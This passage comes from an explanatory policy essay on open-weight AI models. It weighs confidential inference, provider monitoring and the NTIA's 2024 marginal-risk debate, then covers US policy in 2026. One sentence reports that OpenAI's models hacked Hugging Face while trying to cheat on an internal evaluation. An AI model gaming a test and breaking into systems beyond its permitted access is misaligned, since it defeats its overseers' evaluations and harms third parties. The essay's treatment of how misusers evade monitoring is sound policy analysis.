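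A successful check proves that genuine hardware loaded a particular program, but the program could still be harmful. Someone competent has to read the published code and confirm that it doesn't log prompts. The user must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the app that does the checking, which the provider often supplies. The provider, or whoever owns the data centre, has physical access to the machines, and researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection in the laboratory.

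Lee's statement that Maple "can't spy on your conversations" is therefore too strong. If the system works as designed, spying would require attacking the hardware or exploiting a software flaw, which is much harder than opening a database. The provider can still see who pays, when they connect and how much they send. Lee points out that Maple accepts Bitcoin, so a careful user may be able to hide their identity too.

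A provider that seals prompts off from curious employees also prevents its abuse staff from reviewing conversations for threats or referring them to the police. It could put a classifier inside the sealed area, and attestation would let users verify what the classifier does. If the classifier only blocked dangerous requests, the conversations would stay secret, but nobody would investigate the person behind them. If it forwarded suspicious conversations to staff, false alarms would expose some innocent users' conversations. Maple offers a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the cybersecurity safeguards removed from the weights.

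## Do open weights let misusers avoid monitoring, and how much does that matter?

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware escapes the provider's monitoring, as GitHub and other supporters of open weights conceded in 2024. The dispute is about how many dangerous people will do this, and how much the monitoring would otherwise have achieved.

### What the critics told the NTIA

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned about humans losing control of advanced AI, commented that providers can reduce risk by checking prompts, answers and any fine-tuning (MIRI, 2024). It added that other AI systems could perhaps do this checking automatically to preserve users' privacy. Once the weights are widely available, providers can no longer monitor use this way, because users can host the model themselves.

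Automatic checking protects privacy as long as no person sees the results. But suppose software checks a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. Human reviewers would receive about 1,000 harmless conversations and at most 100 dangerous ones.

OpenAI (2024) told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. This is right, but OpenAI didn't show how much the disruption set the groups back.

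A developer that releases a model's weights gives up more than monitoring. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) stressed that the developer's other safeguards are also easy to remove. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly leaves the underlying ability in place, and the developer cannot recall the weights if someone later discovers that the model can do something alarming.

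Withers also explained why the usual defence of open-source software doesn't apply to powerful AI models. Publishing ordinary code helps people find and fix flaws that would hurt its users. With a powerful AI model, some of the danger comes from the user, and more scrutiny of the model does not fix that. He still listed self-hosting among the benefits of open weights, and accepted that many people have legitimate reasons to prefer a model nobody can monitor.

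In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy proposed preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. It also wanted better forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive.

These critics were mostly worried about future models. MIRI thought that the systems of 2024 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that the value of open weights to researchers was a reason to make current models more open. OpenAI wrote that losing safeguards had limited consequences so far because even its best models were not especially risky. MIRI also estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about two years, though it called this estimate naive, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is four months. That leaves very little time to discover a danger in a closed model before an open-weight model has the same ability.

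### Compared with what?

Supporters replied that critics should measure marginal risk, because what matters for policy is the risk that open weights add to what closed models and older technology already make possible. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy & Technology organised a letter to the Commerce Secretary making a similar argument, with nearly 50 signatories.

A comment from researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere (Stanford HAI, 2024) lists five things that an assessment of the risk from open-weight models should cover. For emails that trick people into giving up their passwords, the assessor would first describe who would send them and to whom. The second step is to consider existing attacks and defences, since criminals wrote such emails long before language models and mail filters already stop many of them. The assessor would then look for evidence that an open-weight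 model makes the attack worse, ask how well defenders could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Phishing emails are a favourable example for supporters of open weights. Meta (2024) argued that these emails do no harm until somebody acts on them, so better filters and safer logins help no matter how the criminal wrote them.

The researchers examined studies of seven kinds of misuse and found persuasive evidence of marginal risk for only one, child sexual abuse material. The other six were targeted email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice cloning and intimate images made without consent. Many of the studies had skipped steps, so the lack of persuasive evidence does not mean that the risks are small. In their own preliminary assessments of two of the six, the researchers judged the marginal risk considerable for intimate images and low for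 software that finds security flaws.

The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) also assesses marginal risk, and adds that weights should be restricted only if the risk also exceeds that of the open-weight models already in circulation. This makes sense for a single decision, because blocking a new model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can avoid restriction, and after ten releases the total increase may be large. The NTIA did warn that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

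Meta's other reply was that closed models aren't safe either, since "API safeguards are fallible", insiders can betray a company and thieves can steal weights. MIRI agreed that users can trick closed models into answering and that no monitoring is sure to catch everything. But while misuse at home leaves nothing for anyone else to notice, tricking a closed model leaves a conversation on the provider's servers, and the provider may notice it later and ban the account or call the police.

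The NTIA inferred that adversaries might keep using closed models, because the hackers OpenAI caught had used them even though open ones existed. This was a fair point in 2024, but it is weaker now. MIRI rated Mixtral 8x7B, a leading open-weight model of the time, as level with GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two models the hackers were using, so they had a good reason to risk discovery. They have much less reason when open models trail closed ones by a few months. The sample is also biased, because OpenAI can only catch hackers who use its models and would have missed a group running Llama 2 on its own server.

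### A hypothetical hundred misusers

Once a good open-weight model is released, how much monitoring achieves depends on who switches to the model. The numbers below are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose 100 people try to misuse a monitored service and the provider detects 60 of them. Then 30 of the 100 move to local models. If the provider still detects 60% of the remaining 70, it catches 42, and the number who escape detection rises from 40 to 58.

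This assumes that a local model is good enough for what all 30 want to do. If it is too weak for 20 of them, those 20 might return to the monitored service or give up.

| | Detected | Undetected, with a model good enough for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 60 | 40 |
| 30 move, and local models are good enough for all of them | 42 | 58 |
| 30 move, but 20 find local models too weak and return | 54 | 46 |
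| 30 move, but 20 find local models too weak and give up | 42 | 38 |

In the last case, the provider catches 18 fewer people, but slightly fewer dangerous people remain undetected than before, because 20 of them chose a local model that wasn't capable enough to help them. This is the most favorable of the cases for open weights, and it becomes less likely as local models improve.

It also matters whether the most capable misusers leave. Suppose the 30 who leave are experts who already hid their intentions well, so that the provider was detecting only 10 of them, along with 50 of the other 70. After the experts leave, the provider still detects 50 people, which looks better than 42. But if each expert could do ten times as much harm as anyone else, the people it detects now account for about 14% of the potential harm, down from 41%. So a provider could report a fairly stable number of bans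 while missing most of the potential harm.

Detection also achieves less than these figures suggest, because a banned user can download an open-weight model the next day. Doing so doesn't undo a referral to the police, but providers refer only a tiny fraction of the people they ban.

### Evidence by type of harm

**Sexual images** are the clearest case against open weights. The NTIA found that people were already using open-weight models to make child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. It concluded that the ease and volume of production created risk beyond that from closed models and older technology, and warned that the number of images could overwhelm website moderators and the police.

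Local models are capable enough to cause this harm. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models the NTIA discussed, has 860 million parameters, so its weights take up less than 2 GB at 16 bits each, and an ordinary gaming PC can run it. It is also far smaller than the models the NTIA defines as powerful, so a restriction on the largest models would not have covered it. Closed models contribute to the problem too, and one produced the fake intimate images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

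The NTIA reported in July 2024 that no existing model, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It added that designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. OpenAI had similarly found that GPT-4 posed no significant marginal risk of helping someone create a biological threat. Both findings concern models that are now more than two years old, so they are not a reliable basis for judging Kimi K3.

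The NTIA also considered the marginal risk of **cyberattacks** unclear. It expected scam emails and similar deception to be the most significant problem in the near term. It noted that free hacking tools had been available for years, and that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details.

Events in 2026 make the more relaxed assessments of cyber risk look outdated. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market in June over security concerns. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Neither case involved open weights, and the second involved no human misuser. But the NTIA recommended treating the abilities of the best closed models as an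 early sign of what open models will be able to do, and by that reasoning these incidents are a serious warning about future open models.

It is unclear whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. The July 2026 letter on open weights argued that broad access helps defenders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. His company sells closed models, but he also opposes a ban on open ones, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain his position.

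For **disinformation**, monitoring by AI providers may matter less. The NTIA found that experts disagreed about whether open models added much to the problem, partly because false stories are already cheap to produce and the hard part is getting people to see them. The social network that carries a propaganda campaign is often the company best placed to notice it.

All of this evidence is skewed by what outsiders can observe. OpenAI can report child sexual abuse material because it can inspect what its users upload and request, but no provider can inspect what happens on an offline computer. Local misuse becomes known when somebody shares the results, publishes an altered model or has a computer seized by the police. People who make abusive images often share them, which may be one reason the evidence is strongest for that kind of misuse. A hacker who got help with code has no reason to tell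 anyone which model wrote it.

Published cases therefore can't show whether misusers prefer open or closed models. They also can't show that there is a lot of hidden misuse. The NTIA acknowledged that governments may not have strong enough evidence to justify restricting a model until after its release, when nobody can take the weights back.

### The checks that remain

**Model-sharing platforms** such as Hugging Face can refuse to host models built for abuse. This takes away almost none of users' privacy, because the platform examines a published file, not users' conversations. It doesn't affect copies people already have, and the NTIA noted that altered models are hard to monitor unless someone uploads them publicly. A platform could also require identification from everyone who downloads a model, but that would create a list of people who wanted to use AI privately, which some governments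 would want to obtain.

Third-party hosts can monitor their users as OpenAI does, with the same loss of privacy. They may handle much of the traffic to open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one in four tokens now comes from an open model, and few people can run the largest of these models at home. A misuser who needs the most capable open-weight model will therefore often need a host, but can look for the one that checks its users least or use a confidential service such as Maple AI.

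Cloud companies that rent out servers could verify who their customers are without reading what they write. That would help investigators after a crime, and honest customers would give up only their anonymity. Inspecting what customers run would catch more misuse, but a hospital that rents a server to keep patients' notes away from AI companies would then have the cloud company reading them.

A different approach is to **guard against the harmful act**, whichever tool the person used. The Stanford and Princeton researchers thought the best places to intervene might be here, even for sexual images. OpenAI suggested improving the checks companies make before they manufacture DNA to order, and giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models so they can strengthen their defences. DNA screening affects only people who order DNA, while scanning everything users upload to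 a social network affects far more people, nearly all of them innocent. Police who search a suspect's laptop under a warrant learn a great deal about one person, but usually after the harm has happened.

Mozilla's letter similarly urged the government to regulate how people apply AI rather than the models themselves. That approach suits a bank that uses a model to approve loans, because a regulator can inspect the bank. It is much less effective against someone misusing a model alone at home, because the authorities have no reason to inspect that person until something happens.

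Developers might one day build protection into the weights. MIRI described early research on models that resist retraining for particular dangerous tasks, an approach that would not reduce users' privacy. It cautioned that the approach could not make a model safe to release if the model already had the dangerous ability.

### US policy since 2024

In July 2024, the NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for now. It recommended collecting evidence about the risks, comparing it with thresholds set in advance, and keeping the option of restricting future models. It feared that restrictions would hold back research and would achieve little if other countries kept releasing weights. The plan depended on the government monitoring the risks and responding to them, but the NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do this for many of them.

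By 2026 the debate in Washington was largely about China. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, which restricts US firms' dealings with listed companies, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. According to Forlini, they wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a third concern, stolen intellectual property, and said the government would examine the models for it and might sanction their developers.

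No general ban had followed by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described narrower measures, including banning government purchases and supporting American open-weight models. In November the administration issued new rules against China's indirect use of American technology. These rules restrict remote access to advanced chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026), but they don't stop an American from downloading a Chinese model.

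A ban on Chinese open-weight models would do little to bring misusers back under monitoring. Companies would mostly obey it, but a criminal who already had the weights could keep using them privately. Law-abiding users who want privacy would be the most likely to lose out, because several of the best models for a laptop, including the Qwen family, are Chinese.

Testing a model before its release is more promising, since that is the developer's last chance to withhold it. In July the administration was close to finishing a voluntary framework under which companies would submit their most advanced models for government review before releasing them. Conditions that apply after release are much harder to impose on open weights. Anthropic could promise the government to report malicious activity on its closed models, but no developer could keep that promise for a model running on other people's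 computers.
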